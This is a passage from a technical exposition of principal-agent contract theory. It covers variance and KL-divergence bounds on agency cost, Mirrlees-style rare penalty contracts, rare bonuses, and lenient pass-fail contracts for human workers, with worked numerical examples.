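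χ² = exp(n) − 1.

In general, each further independent signal multiplies 1 + χ² by the same factor. With the floor at −10 ln 2, the agency cost is at least

1.25 × 0.64 / (exp(n) − 1) = 0.8 / (exp(n) − 1).

The bound is about 0.015 with four signals and 0.00000009 with sixteen. The tangent method replaces 0.8 with about 13.2, which raises the bound at four signals to 0.25 but doesn't change how fast it falls as the number of signals grows.

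χ² is much smaller if the monitoring system sorts the raw data into categories and reports only the category. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) analyses such systems using a variable built from the same likelihood ratio, and represents each category by the variable's average within it. If a system reports only whether the log-likelihood score of sixteen signals is positive, χ² falls from 8.9 million to about 41.

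### The contract that would attain the bound

Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality only if v is a linear function of R. The contract with the smallest variance is therefore

v(x) = c(a*) + (Δ/χ²)(1 − R(x)).

Since R can't be negative, this contract never gives the agent utility above c(a*) + Δ/χ². If he works, he almost always gets close to that maximum. The incentive comes from very low utility after signals that are much more likely if he shirks.

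With sixteen normal signals, the contract sets utility below −1 whenever the average signal is below about −0.55. Even an agent who shirks produces such a low average only 1.4% of the time, yet these cases provide about 96% of the incentive. At an average of −1, the contract takes about 78 from the agent, which sets his utility at about −2,384, but a utility floor of −1 permits taking only 6.9. If the principal replaced every utility below −1 with −1, shirking would lower the agent's average utility from pay by only about 0.05, less than the 0.8 he saves by doing so.

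The bound is therefore loose when pay has a floor. With these signals, the bound falls like exp(−n), but Frick and colleagues show that the agency cost falls only like exp(−n/2), the rate given by the KL divergence.

Minimising variance also minimises the wage bill when the agent's utility of money is √(2w), a case Chade and Swinkels (2025) study in *Initiative*. Then h(v) = v²/2, which has a constant curvature of 1. If R is bounded and the agent's outside option is good enough that the contract never has to give him negative utility, the agency cost of deterring a single deviation is exactly Δ²/(2χ²). They also show that, for a broad class of utility functions, the cheapest contract approaches the square-root one as the outside option grows.

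Their main subject is an agent who can avoid effort altogether by choosing a safe project with middling results. For example, a university may want ambitious research but see only what a researcher publishes. The principal starts with the contract that would motivate effort if she could see which project he chose. Let G be what he would gain under that contract by switching to the safe project. Deterring the switch then adds

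G² / (2 × the part of the variance of R that information about effort does not explain),

where R compares the safe project with the target. The extra cost is high if output reveals little about the choice of project beyond what it reveals about effort.

For other risk-averse agents, the cheapest contract makes h′(v), rather than v, linear in R wherever the floor doesn't bind. With several deviations, h′(v) is a linear function of all their ratios. Azevedo and Wolff use this to calculate the contract numerically. Their algorithm solves the problem with a few incentive constraints, finds the agent's most profitable remaining deviation, adds a constraint to rule it out, and repeats until no profitable deviation remains. In their benchmarks this takes about 3 to 14 milliseconds. They impose a wage floor partly because an optimal contract often doesn't exist without one. If R is unbounded, h′(v)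 would have to be negative after some signals, which is impossible at any wage.

### Continuous effort

If effort is continuous, the agent can deviate by as little as he likes. Cutting effort by a small amount ε saves him about c′(a)ε. The chi-squared divergence is then about I(a)ε², where I(a) is the Fisher information, the variance of the slope of ln p(x | a) in a. The ε cancels, leaving

Var(v) ≥ c′(a)² / I(a).

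Statisticians use both variance bounds as limits on how precise an estimate can be. Suppose a contract makes the agent indifferent between all his actions and the outside option. His average utility from pay then equals c(a) for every action a, so v(x) is an unbiased estimate of c(a). The variance of this estimate is at least Δ²/χ² by the Chapman-Robbins inequality and at least c′(a)²/I(a) by the Cramér-Rao inequality. Sugaya and Wolitzky use a chi-squared bound of this kind for repeated games.

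The Fisher information in n independent signals is n times that in one, so this bound falls only in proportion to 1/n. Suppose the agent with sixteen normal signals can choose any effort a between 0 and 1, at a cost of 0.8a, and the signals have mean a. Deterring a drop from 1 to 0 requires a variance of only 0.00000007. To deter a drop from 1 to 0.9, the variance must be at least 0.037, and for the smallest deviations it must be at least 0.04. With sixteen signals, it is much easier to detect an agent who does nothing than one who does slightly too little.

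The Fisher bound holds whatever other deviations the agent can make. But a contract that deters only small deviations may leave a large one profitable. In Azevedo and Wolff's main example, which has normally distributed output, log utility and a wage floor, this happens when the agent's outside option is equivalent to a wage of −$1,000, but not at any of the positive values they plot.

### The rent of a risk-neutral agent

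The variance bound is zero for a risk-neutral agent, but a wage floor can still leave him a rent. Suppose he can choose between the target action and a deviation that takes no effort, and wages can't be negative. Let M be the largest ratio, across all signals, of a signal's probability under the target action to its probability under the deviation.

Utility is now just money, so the incentive constraint is E[w(x)(1 − R(x)) | a*] ≥ Δ. The factor 1 − R(x) is never more than 1 − 1/M, and wages are never negative, so

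E[w(x) | a*] ≥ ΔM/(M − 1).

The principal can achieve this by paying only after the signal with the highest ratio. The first-best cost is Δ, so the agent's rent, and the agency cost, is

Δ / (M − 1).

With the 90% verdict, M is 9 and the rent is 0.8/8 = 0.1, as in the earlier example. With two independent verdicts, the principal pays 1 if both are good and nothing otherwise. M rises to 81, and the rent falls to 0.01.

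The rent depends on the strongest evidence that the agent took the target action, while χ² depends heavily on evidence that he didn't. In the scanning example, M is 4.95, so the rent is about a quarter of Δ. Suppose another scanner gives clean results 80% of the time after careful work and 1% after careless work. The rent falls to Δ/79, but χ² falls from 63 to 3.9, so a risk-averse worker's utility would have to vary far more.

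With normal signals M is infinite, and the principal can push the rent towards zero by paying enormous rewards for extremely high signals. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) rules this out by requiring that pay never falls as the signal rises, and never rises faster than the signal. If pay rose faster, the agent could gain by borrowing to inflate the result. The best contract then works like a stock option. It pays nothing up to a threshold, called the strike price, and above that pay rises one for one with the signal. The agent's pay exceeds his effort cost by the average amount the option would pay him if he shirked.

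Suppose effort costs 0.5 and raises the mean of a normal signal from 0 to 1. The strike price is then 0.5 whatever the signal's variance. The agent's rent is about 0.20 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.04 if the principal uses the average of four such signals. If effort costs less than 0.5, the strike price is higher, and the agent reaches it mainly by luck. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) shows that a more precise signal then weakens the agent's incentives, which offsets part of the saving.

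### Bounds on the loss of welfare

A rent is itself only a transfer from the principal to the agent, but it can lead the principal to settle for too little effort. Suppose the 90% verdict is now the outcome itself: success is worth y to the principal and failure nothing, and effort raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Effort adds 0.8y to average revenue and costs the agent 0.8, so it raises total welfare whenever y exceeds 1. But the principal has to pay 0.9 for it, so she wants it only if y exceeds 1.125. When y is just below 1.125, she forgoes effort and total welfare is about 0.1125. With effort it would be about 0.2125, or 1.89 times as high.

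Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, calculate how high this ratio can go. In their model, both parties are risk-neutral, wages can't be negative, the outside option is worth zero, and output is the only signal. They also assume that:

- higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort;
- the cost of making the highest output slightly more likely never falls as effort rises;
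- total welfare has a single peak as effort rises.

Let πe be the probability of the highest output at effort level e, with levels numbered from 1 to E. The ratio of the best possible welfare to welfare under the principal's preferred contract is then at most

1 + the sum from e = 2 to E of (πe − πe−1)/πe,

which is itself at most 1 + ln(πE/π1). With two effort levels, the first bound is 2 − π1/π2. In the example this is 2 − 1/9, or about 1.89, so the example reaches the bound.

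The proof first shows that the agent's rent at an effort level is at most the total welfare at the level below. The principal's profit from inducing a level is therefore at least the welfare gained by moving up to it from the level below. If she chooses a level lower than the one that maximizes welfare, her profit there, and so also total welfare there, must be at least the welfare gain from each step between the two levels. There are at most E − 1 steps, so the maximum welfare is at most E times the actual welfare.

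This limit of E cannot be lowered, because Balmaceda and colleagues construct cases where the probability of the highest output grows geometrically with effort and the ratio comes arbitrarily close to E. If πE/π1 is at most r but the number of effort levels is unlimited, the worst case is 1 + ln r. The worst case is still E if the principal may use only pay that is linear in output, provided such pay can implement every effort level, though linear pay may still do worse than the best contract in a particular case. If the agent has several identical, independent tasks with two effort levels each, the ratio is always below 2.

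The bound rises as the highest output becomes stronger evidence of effort, even though the agency cost falls under the rent formula. If the chance of success without effort is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio can reach 1.99. But the principal now chooses too little effort only if y lies between about 0.90 and 0.91, rather than between 1 and 1.125. She makes this mistake in far fewer cases, but each mistake loses a larger share of the possible welfare because an agent who makes no effort now produces almost nothing.

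## Using rare, extreme payments when data are poor

For the agent with effort cost 0.8, the lower bound mΔ²/(2χ²) on the agency cost is zero without a wage floor, because the curvature of h approaches zero as his utility falls. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, Mirrlees (1999) gives conditions under which the principal can bring the agency cost itself as close to zero as she likes, even if she sees only one noisy signal. Her contract pays a flat wage after almost every signal and punishes the agent very severely after the worst ones. The argument had circulated since 1975.

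### A severe penalty for very bad signals

Give the agent with effort cost 0.8 a single normal signal with variance 1 and a mean of 1 if he works and 0 if he shirks. He gets a flat wage unless the signal falls below a cutoff t, in which case his utility drops by P. Let q* be the probability of a signal below t if he works, and q the probability if he shirks. He works if P(q − q*) is at least 0.8. With the smallest penalty that achieves this, an agent who works has an expected penalty of

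Pq* = 0.8 / (q/q* − 1).

This depends only on the ratio q/q*. Every signal below the cutoff t is at least exp(1/2 − t) times as likely if he shirks, so the ratio grows without limit as the cutoff falls. *Divide and Confer* (2025) calls the result Mirrlees's "unpleasant theorem" and gives the same intuition, that punishment works best in the tail because a deviation raises the probability of signals there by the largest factor.

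With a cutoff of −2, q is 0.02275 and q* is 0.00135. The penalty must be 0.8/(q − q*) = 0.8/0.0214, or about 37 units of utility, but it lowers the expected utility of an agent who works by only 0.05. To make up for this, the flat wage gives him a utility of 0.85 instead of 0.8. A negative wage in the table is a payment from the agent to the principal.

| Cutoff | Penalty in utility | Expected penalty if he works | Usual wage | Wage below the cutoff | Average wage |
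|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.9 | 0.134 | 27.2 | −17.8 | 26.1 |
| −2 | 37 | 0.050 | 19.0 | −36.3 | 18.9 |
| −3 | 607 | 0.019 | 17.1 | −64.1 | 17.1 |
| −4 | 25,490 | 0.007 | 16.5 | −101.5 | 16.5 |

The first-best cost is 16.1. As the cutoff moves from −1 to −3, the variance of the agent's utility rises from about 0.8 to 12, yet the contract gets cheaper. The added variance comes from very low utilities, where h has almost no curvature. The principal pays for the expected penalty, at about 50 in wages per unit of utility when the penalty is small.

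This signal is much weaker than the earlier verdict that was right 90% of the time, with a χ² of 1.7 compared with 7.1. But the contract with a cutoff of −2 costs less, at 18.9 compared with 20.6 for the best contract based on the verdict. The verdict contract costs more because a bad verdict is only nine times as likely when the agent shirks as when the agent works, and there is no worse result for which the principal could reserve the punishment.

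The penalties must be far larger if the agent can also reduce his effort slightly. Suppose he can choose any effort a between 0 and 1 at a cost of 0.8a, and the signal has mean a. The penalty multiplied by the density of the signal at the cutoff t must now be at least 0.8, and the expected penalty shrinks only about as fast as 0.8/(1 − t). To reduce it to 0.05, the principal needs a cutoff of −15 and a penalty of about 8 × 10⁵⁵.

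### Why there is no best contract

There is no cheapest contract that makes the agent work. Only a flat wage costs exactly the first-best amount, 16.1, and under a flat wage the agent shirks. Every contract that makes him work costs more, and the principal can always find a cheaper one by lowering the cutoff far enough and raising the penalty to match.

Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, trace the problem to the limit of the sequence of contracts. Once the cutoff is below a particular signal, say −6, the agent gets the flat wage after that signal. The same is true of every other signal, so the contracts converge to a flat wage, which gives the agent no incentive.

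A best contract exists under further restrictions. Hart and Grossman assume finitely many signals, each with a probability that stays above some positive minimum whatever the agent does. Kadan and colleagues allow far more general signals and contracts that randomise, but require lower limits on both the agent's utility and the principal's losses. Azevedo and Wolff find a unique best contract even for normally distributed output, provided there is a wage floor and a good enough outside option.

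The utility function can also be the reason there is no best contract, rather than unbounded likelihood ratios. Swinkels and Moroni construct examples in *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem*. If utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as ln(w) does at zero, then for some effort costs there is no best contract.

### A large bonus for very good signals

In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) derive a result that looks like the mirror image of Mirrlees's. Their principal pays for data and chooses when to stop collecting it. She summarises the data in a score s, the difference between what she observed and what she would expect on average from the target effort. The score has mean zero if the agent chooses the target effort. She can arrange any distribution of scores with mean zero and finite variance, at an expected cost equal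 to its variance. Wages can't go below a floor w0, and there is no participation constraint, so the first-best cost is w0.

A small cut in effort doesn't pay if E[s × u(w(s)) | a*] is at least c′(a*). Georgiadis and Szentes show that the principal can meet this condition at a total cost as close to w0 as she likes if, for some number ζ greater than 1,

u′(w)³/u″(w) × u(w)^(−(ζ − 1)/ζ) → −∞ as w → ∞.

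Since h″ = −u″/(u′)³, the condition requires h″(v) × v^((ζ − 1)/ζ) to approach zero as v grows. The curvature of h must therefore fall to zero at least as fast as some negative power of v. With constant relative risk aversion γ below 1, h(v) is proportional to v^(1/(1 − γ)), and the condition holds if γ is below 1/2. At γ = 1/2, h is quadratic, so its curvature is constant and the condition fails.

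The proof in Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), *Supplement to "Optimal Monitoring Design"*, uses a score with only two values. The score equals n with probability 1/(1 + n^(1+ζ)) and otherwise equals −n^(−ζ), just below zero. Its variance, and so the cost of the data, is n^(1−ζ), which vanishes as n grows because ζ is greater than 1. The agent gets the minimum wage unless the score is n, when he gets a bonus worth about c′(a*)n^ζ in utility. If h grows like v^k, the average cost of this bonus is roughly proportional to n^(ζ(k−1)−1). This cost also vanishes if k is less than 1 + 1/ζ, which is possible with ζ above 1 only if k is less than 2.

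For example, let γ be 1/3, the wage floor 0, c′(a*) = 0.8 and ζ = 1.5. With n = 100, the principal pays a bonus of about 12,300 once in 100,000 times, at an average cost of 0.12, and the data cost another 0.10. With n = 10,000, the principal pays a bonus of about 390 million once in ten billion times, at an average cost of 0.04, and the data cost another 0.01.

But this result covers only small cuts in effort. The bonus adds only c′(a*)/n to the agent's average utility, or 0.008 when n is 100. The agent prefers to make no effort, because he loses at most that amount and saves the entire cost of the target action. Georgiadis and Szentes check large deviations, but only for utility functions that fail the condition above, such as those with constant relative risk aversion between 1/2 and 1.

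No other contract would fix this. If zero effort involves no disutility, the agent can guarantee himself a payoff of at least u(w0) by doing nothing. He therefore works only if his pay gives him an average utility of at least u(w0) + c(a*). By Jensen's inequality, the principal must then pay him at least h(u(w0) + c(a*)) on average, which is more than w0.

The same difficulty arises with the normal signal. If the agent gets a bonus only above a high cutoff, the bonus must be worth at least 0.8 on average to an agent who works, because a shirker's chance of getting it can't be below zero. A penalty, by contrast, can deter shirking while costing an agent who works almost nothing on average. In Azevedo and Wolff's example, the agent with a very poor outside option gives up for a similar reason: his contract pays nothing until output is close to the intended level.

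A rare bonus is therefore more plausible as an addition to monitoring that already prevents large cuts in effort. If an employer can see that someone is at work but not how carefully he works, the bonus only has to deter carelessness. The less effort the agent can still withhold, the closer the principal can get to w0.

### Floors and bounded utility

Suppose the earlier wage floor of −10 ln 2 applies, so that the agent's utility has to stay between −1 and 1. By Rahman's formula for bounded payments, shirking can then lower his expected utility from wages by at most 0.77 with one normal signal. That is less than the 0.8 he saves by shirking, so no wages within these bounds would make him work. When the principal could fine him 101.5, she got within 0.4 of the first best with the same signal.

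A floor on money is not always enough to rule out Mirrlees's contract. An agent with log utility can't lose more than his wealth, but his utility falls without limit as his wealth approaches zero. Taking all but one cent from a millionaire of this kind lowers his utility by about 18. To lower it by 37, the principal would have to leave him a few billionths of a cent, and the contract works only if he dreads the difference. Georgiadis and Szentes exclude such cases by assuming that marginal utility is finite at the wage floor. Kadan and colleagues consider a lower bound on utility "exceedingly mild" as an assumption, and note that it rules out Mirrlees's example. (The abstract of Mirrlees's article describes the agent's utility as bounded, which in this setting can only mean bounded from above.)

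The best defence of the contract is that the punishment may be less extreme in money than in utility. In the table, a penalty of 607 units of utility corresponds to a payment of 64, less than four times the agent's usual wage. He might be able to post that as a bond. However, the figure depends on his utility still falling exponentially at losses far beyond any he has experienced, and the principal can do little to check this.

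*Divide and Confer* analyses a problem in which the principal can't use payments and has to spread punishment over a range of events instead of concentrating it on one. The outcome then stays a fixed distance from the first best.

A rare bonus can't motivate the agent in the table, because his utility never reaches 1 however much he gets. For agents whose utility has no upper limit, a rare bonus depends on whether the principal can pay it. Kadan and colleagues point out that a firm can't pay its chief executive more than the firm is worth, but that it's less obvious why the firm's possible worth should have a fixed limit.

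### Enforcement and commitment

Common-law courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the loss. If the contract works, every agent the principal punishes did the work, even though she punishes only after a signal below −3, which is at least 33 times as likely if the agent shirked. A judge who understands this has a good reason to let the agent off, and so does a principal who wants to keep him, but an agent who expects to be let off has no reason to work.

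A principal who owes a bonus is tempted to keep the money. In the example with n = 100, she saves 12,300 by denying that the score was high, and an agent who has never received a bonus can't tell whether she is cheating. She would also like to stop paying for data once the agent has acted, because she already knows what he did. Georgiadis and Szentes assume she can commit to both the monitoring and the wages. In practice, an outsider would have to record the signal and hold the money, or insure the bonus. Using an outsider helps with penalties too, because the principal gains by reporting a bad signal if she collects the fine.

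### Errors in the tails

The penalty contract depends on probabilities that the principal has almost no chance of measuring, because an agent who works produces a signal below −3 only about once in 32,000 tries.

If the principal uses the contract with a cutoff of −3 but the signal's standard deviation is 0.9 instead of 1, shirking costs the agent only 0.26 in expected penalties, so he shirks. If the standard deviation is 1.1, an agent who works has an expected penalty of 0.084 instead of 0.019, and he turns the contract down if he knows this. With a cutoff of −1, the same errors would change the cost of shirking only to 0.71 and 0.87 respectively, though he would still turn the contract down if the standard deviation were 1.1.

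Rare, extreme penalties can work less well if the tails have a different shape. Azevedo and Wolff give the score for Student's t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. This score returns to zero at extreme outcomes. With five degrees of freedom and the same shift in the mean, a signal below the cutoff is at most about 3.6 times as likely after shirking as after working, wherever the principal sets the cutoff. An agent who works would then face an expected penalty of at least 0.3. The principal can't compensate the agent for this penalty, because the agent's utility would have to exceed 1.

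Mirrlees's contract provides all of its incentive through the wages paid after very unlikely outcomes. Ordinary contracts depend much less on those wages. When Azevedo and Wolff solved the same problem with two numerical methods, one method gave erratic wages after very unlikely outcomes, but the expected wage bill was essentially the same under both.

### When to consider one

A rare penalty is worth considering only if the principal can answer yes to each of these questions:

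- Is there a set of bad signals that shirking makes at least 1 + Δ/ε times as likely, where ε is the expected penalty she is willing to compensate? With Δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, this ratio is 41.
- Can the agent bear a penalty of Δ/(q − q*), and will a court enforce it?
- Has she seen these signals often enough, from agents she knows had worked, to estimate q* without assuming a shape for the tail?
- Does the agent still accept the contract and work if her estimates of q and q* are somewhat wrong?
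- Does someone with no stake in the result record the signal?

To use a rare bonus, the principal needs other monitoring that already prevents large cuts in effort. The money it takes to give the agent a level of utility must also grow more slowly than the square of that utility, at least up to the size of the bonus. She needs the funds to pay the bonus and a way to prove that she will. If a rare penalty fails only because the agent can't bear one of the required size, she should look for more signals before trying a harsher punishment.

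## Designing a pass-fail contract on rich data

A wage floor stops the principal from threatening ruinously low pay, but with enough signals she can get close to the first-best cost without such threats. Frick and colleagues prove that two wage levels are enough, and that the agency cost then falls exponentially as the number of signals grows.

In their main theorem, the agent chooses once from a finite list of actions and the principal then sees n independent signals. Let r be the smallest value of KL(a, a*) among the deviations a that cost the agent less than the target. The agency cost is

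exp(−rn + o(n)),

where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. The formula holds for the cheapest contract of any kind and also for the cheapest contract with two wages.

The theorem assumes that every action has its own signal distribution and that no signal rules out any action. The agent must be risk-averse, with a marginal utility of money that falls to zero as his wage rises. The wage floor must be low enough that he would prefer his outside option to earning that wage, even if he chose the least costly action. No other action may cost him exactly as much as the target.

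The rate r is 3.2 for the scans that come out clean 99% of the time after careful work and 20% of the time after careless work, so in the long run each extra scan divides the agency cost by about 24. For normal signals whose mean is 1 if the agent works and 0 if he shirks, r is 1/2, and ten extra signals divide the cost by about 150. The agent's utility function and the size of his saving don't affect r, so the theorem also implies a ranking of monitoring systems.

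### Writing the contract

The principal can write a contract that achieves this rate as follows:

1. List the actions that cost the agent less than the target.
2. For each such deviation a, work out the log-likelihood score to expect if the agent chooses a. This is −KL(a, a*).
3. Set the cutoff for that score just above this expected value.
4. Pay the high wage if the signals reach every cutoff, and the low wage otherwise.
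5. Solve for the two wages from the incentive and participation constraints.

The last step is to set the agent's utilities after a pass and a fail. Let p* be the probability that he passes if he chooses the target action a*, and p(a) the probability if he chooses a. To deter a, the utility after a pass must exceed the utility after a fail by at least [c(a*) − c(a)]/[p* − p(a)]. The principal calculates this minimum gap for every action with c(a) < c(a*) and uses the largest, D. The agent is then just willing to participate if a pass gives him utility c(a*) + (1 − p*)D and a fail gives him D less.

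She still has to check that the low wage is above the floor and that the agent does not prefer a costlier action. With enough signals, both conditions hold. The utility from a pass approaches c(a*), so an agent who chose a costlier action would lose even if he always passed. If the low wage is below the floor, she can raise the cutoffs a little, which makes less costly deviations fail more often and reduces D.

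The widget worker's checks pass with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at low, middle and high effort, and these effort levels cost him 0, 0.6 and 1. If the principal wants high effort and has twenty checks, she needs only one cutoff, because the scores against low and middle effort both rise with the number of passes. She fails the worker if ten or fewer checks pass, because ten is the expected number at middle effort. He then fails 0.3% of the time with high effort, 59% with middle effort and 99.9% with low effort.

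Deterring middle effort requires a utility difference of 0.68, and deterring low effort requires 1.003, so D is the larger value, 1.003. Low effort determines the difference in pay because it saves the worker more, even though middle effort determines the cutoff because it is harder to detect.

For the agent with effort cost 0.8 and sixteen normal signals, the principal can set the cutoff for the average signal at 0, its expected value if the agent shirks. The principal then pays the agent about 16.1 after a pass and collects about 5.9 from the agent after a fail. An agent who works fails about three times in 100,000, and the agency cost is 0.0018.

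### From agency cost to false negatives

The proof uses the fact that the agency cost is the gap in Jensen's inequality when participation holds with equality. The tangent-line method already gave a lower bound on this gap, equal to the variance of v times the smallest value of a ratio that compares h with its tangent. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) shows that the variance times the largest value of the same ratio is an upper bound. If the utilities in the contract stay within fixed limits, both values of the ratio are positive and finite, so the agency cost falls at the same exponential rate as the variance.

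In the contract with sixteen signals, the variance is 0.000081 and the ratio ranges from about 23 to 125, so the agency cost must lie between about 0.0018 and 0.010. It is at the bottom of this range because nearly all the variance comes from the low utility after a fail, where the ratio is smallest.

Now suppose there are only two actions. Let α be the probability of a false negative, in which the agent works but fails, and β the probability of a false positive, in which he shirks but passes. With a saving of Δ from shirking, D is Δ/(1 − α − β), and the variance of his utility if he works is

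α(1 − α)Δ² / (1 − α − β)².

When α is small, raising β from 0 to 1/2 multiplies the variance by only about four. Dividing α by 1,000 divides the variance by at least 1,000. With good data, the principal should therefore accept many false positives in return for fewer false negatives.

A false positive weakens the agent's incentive, but the principal can restore it by widening the gap between the high and low wages. This costs her little, because an agent who works almost never gets the low wage. With a false negative, however, an agent who worked does get the low wage, and the principal has to compensate him in advance for that risk.

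### Lenient cutoffs

An example with three scans shows how much leniency can save. The worker has effort cost 0.8 and the same utility of money as before, and the principal can fail him after one, two or three bad scans.

| Bad scans needed to fail | Careful worker fails | Careless worker fails | Wage after a pass | Wage after a fail | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 99.2% | 17.4 | −0.1 | 0.80 |
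| 2 | 0.03% | 89.6% | 16.1 | −0.9 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 51.2% | 16.1 | −5.7 | 0.00006 |

Failing the worker after one bad scan costs the principal about 14,000 times as much as waiting for three, even though it catches carelessness best. A careless worker has nearly an even chance of passing the three-scan test, but he gains nothing from carelessness because the penalty for failing it is larger.

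With normal signals, a cutoff of t on the average signal makes the false-negative probability fall at rate (1 − t)²/2. The rate is 1/2 at t = 0 but only 1/8 at t = 0.5, halfway between the expected averages for shirking and working. A principal who uses the halfway cutoff therefore needs four times as many signals as one who uses a cutoff of 0 for the same false-negative probability.

The principal can't keep lowering the cutoff. As the number of signals grows, a shirker becomes almost certain to pass any cutoff set a fixed distance below his expected average, and the low wage needed to deter him eventually falls below the floor. A cutoff very slightly below his expected average can still work. With sixteen signals and a floor of −6.9, the best pass-fail contract has a cutoff of about −0.035 and reduces the agency cost from 0.0018 to 0.0012.

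The pass-fail contract differs from Mirrlees's, which threatens a deviating agent with a very severe penalty that he is very unlikely to suffer. With rich data, a shirker falls short of any cutoff above his expected score with probability approaching one, so a moderate penalty is enough. As n grows, the low wage in the two-action contract approaches the wage whose utility just offsets the disutility of shirking.

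Frick and colleagues connect leniency with a 1998 survey by Joseph and Kalwani of firms that pay bonuses. The most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers received one. That fits the theorem, although firms may have other reasons for paying most workers a bonus.

### Why the cost falls at the KL rate

How small can the principal make α if she tolerates a fixed probability ε of a false positive? Stein's lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, gives the answer. As Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024) state it in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, the smallest possible α satisfies

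ln α = −n KL(a, a*) + o(n).

The rate is the same for every ε between 0 and 1. It comes from Sanov's theorem, which concerns the frequencies of signals in a sample. If the signals come from p*, the probability that their observed frequencies fall in some set falls at a rate equal to the smallest KL(f, p*) over frequencies f in that set. (The set has to satisfy a mild regularity condition.)

Here the relevant set consists of the frequencies that make the agent fail. Write p for the deviation's distribution. For any frequencies f, the average score is KL(f, p) − KL(f, p*). At the lenient cutoff, the agent fails if this is at most −KL(p, p*). Rearranging gives

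KL(f, p*) ≥ KL(p, p*) + KL(f, p) ≥ KL(p, p*).

Both inequalities become equalities when f = p. So when an agent who works fails the test, his signals most likely look like typical signals from the deviation. This is why the rate is KL(deviation, target) and not KL(target, deviation).

With ten scans, for instance, the lenient test fails a worker if eight or more are bad. The formula exp(−10 × 3.19) gives a false-negative probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the exact value is 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

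When there are several deviations, the agent can fail any of several tests. The probability of failing at least one is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, and the largest soon dominates. The overall rate is therefore the smallest KL divergence, r.

Versions of the theorem also hold without independent draws. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends Stein's lemma to continuous and correlated data. Frick and colleagues extend the contract result to signals that follow a Markov chain, in which each signal's distribution depends on the one before, and to a single measurement whose noise shrinks. In both cases the lenient pass-fail contract still achieves the best possible rate, although the formula for the rate changes.

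### Why no other contract converges faster

We still need to show that a contract with many wage levels can't do better. With two actions, as before, pay need only depend on the score and never falls as the score rises. With many signals, the score is close to KL(a*, a) if the agent works and to −KL(a, a*) if he deviates.

Suppose the variance of the agent's utility under the target falls at rate s, as exp(−sn). Pick a score below the one expected from working. If an agent who works scores at or below it with probability q, and his utility there is lower by d than at a typical score, the variance is roughly at least q(d/2)². So if q falls more slowly than exp(−sn), d must approach zero, and the contract must become flat over all such scores.

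Suppose that s is greater than KL(a, a*). By the calculation above, the probability that an agent who works scores as low as a typical deviator falls at rate KL(a, a*), which is slower than s. The flat part of the contract must then extend below the deviator's typical score. A deviator would therefore avoid the effort of working and still get almost the same pay as an agent who works. The incentive constraint fails, so s can't exceed KL(a, a*).

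The lenient pass-fail contract pays the same wage over as wide a range of scores as the incentive constraint allows. Adding more wage levels can save money only at scores that an agent who works almost never gets. The argument depends on the utilities in the contract staying within fixed limits. The floor limits them from below, and the assumption that marginal utility falls to zero keeps the best contract from using ever-higher wages.

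### Linear pay

Many real contracts pay in proportion to measured performance. Frick and colleagues call a contract linear if it attaches a payment b(x) to each signal and the wage is the average of these payments. The agent's wage then varies with every signal, even when the signals as a whole leave no doubt that he worked. The wage's variance is the variance of b(x) divided by n, so the agency cost can't fall exponentially. They prove that the agency cost is at least of order 1/n, provided the curvature of h doesn't approach zero.

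A principal cannot avoid this by making b(x) closer to constant as n grows. Any signal that is possible after the deviation is also possible after the target, so b(x) would be nearly constant for an agent who deviates too. His average pay would barely depend on what he did, so he would deviate.

Under a linear contract, the principal pays the agent with normal signals 16.1 times the average signal, plus about 13/n to compensate him for risk. The extra payment is exactly the agency cost. This contract ignores the wage floor, but Frick and colleagues note that the cost remains of order 1/n if any wage below the floor is raised to it. The table compares the linear contract's agency cost with that of pass-fail contracts.

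| Signals | Pass-fail, cutoff 0 | Pass-fail, cutoff 0.5 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | Impossible | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 19.5 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.0018 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

With two signals, linear pay is cheaper than the lenient pass-fail contract. An agent who works would fail the lenient test 8% of the time, and because his utility can't exceed 1, compensating him for that risk takes a very high wage. From three signals on, the lenient contract is cheaper, and by ten signals linear pay costs nearly thirty times as much. But the pass-fail contract with the halfway cutoff still costs more than linear pay at ten signals, so a principal considering a switch from linear pay to a bonus should choose the cutoff carefully.

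Frick and colleagues derive a simple upper bound on the agency cost with cutoff 0, which for this agent is

16 exp(−n/2) / [0.2 − 2 exp(−n/2)]

when n is at least 5. It gives 0.58 at ten signals and 0.004 at twenty. The true costs in the table are more than ten times lower, but even the bound is well below the cost of linear pay.

Linear pay doesn't always approach the first best, even with unlimited data. Frick and colleagues show that it does if the floor is low enough and the target's signal distribution is not a mixture of the other actions' distributions. If it is such a mixture, whether linear pay approaches the first best depends on first-best wages. With unlimited data the agent bears no risk, so the principal needs average payments that equal the first-best wage h(c(a*)) under the target and are at most h(c(a)) under each deviation. These constraints have the same form as those in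 the mixture test, with first-best wages in place of effort costs. Given a low enough floor, linear pay can therefore approach the first best exactly when no mixture of other actions that reproduces the target's signal distribution has a lower average first-best wage than the target.

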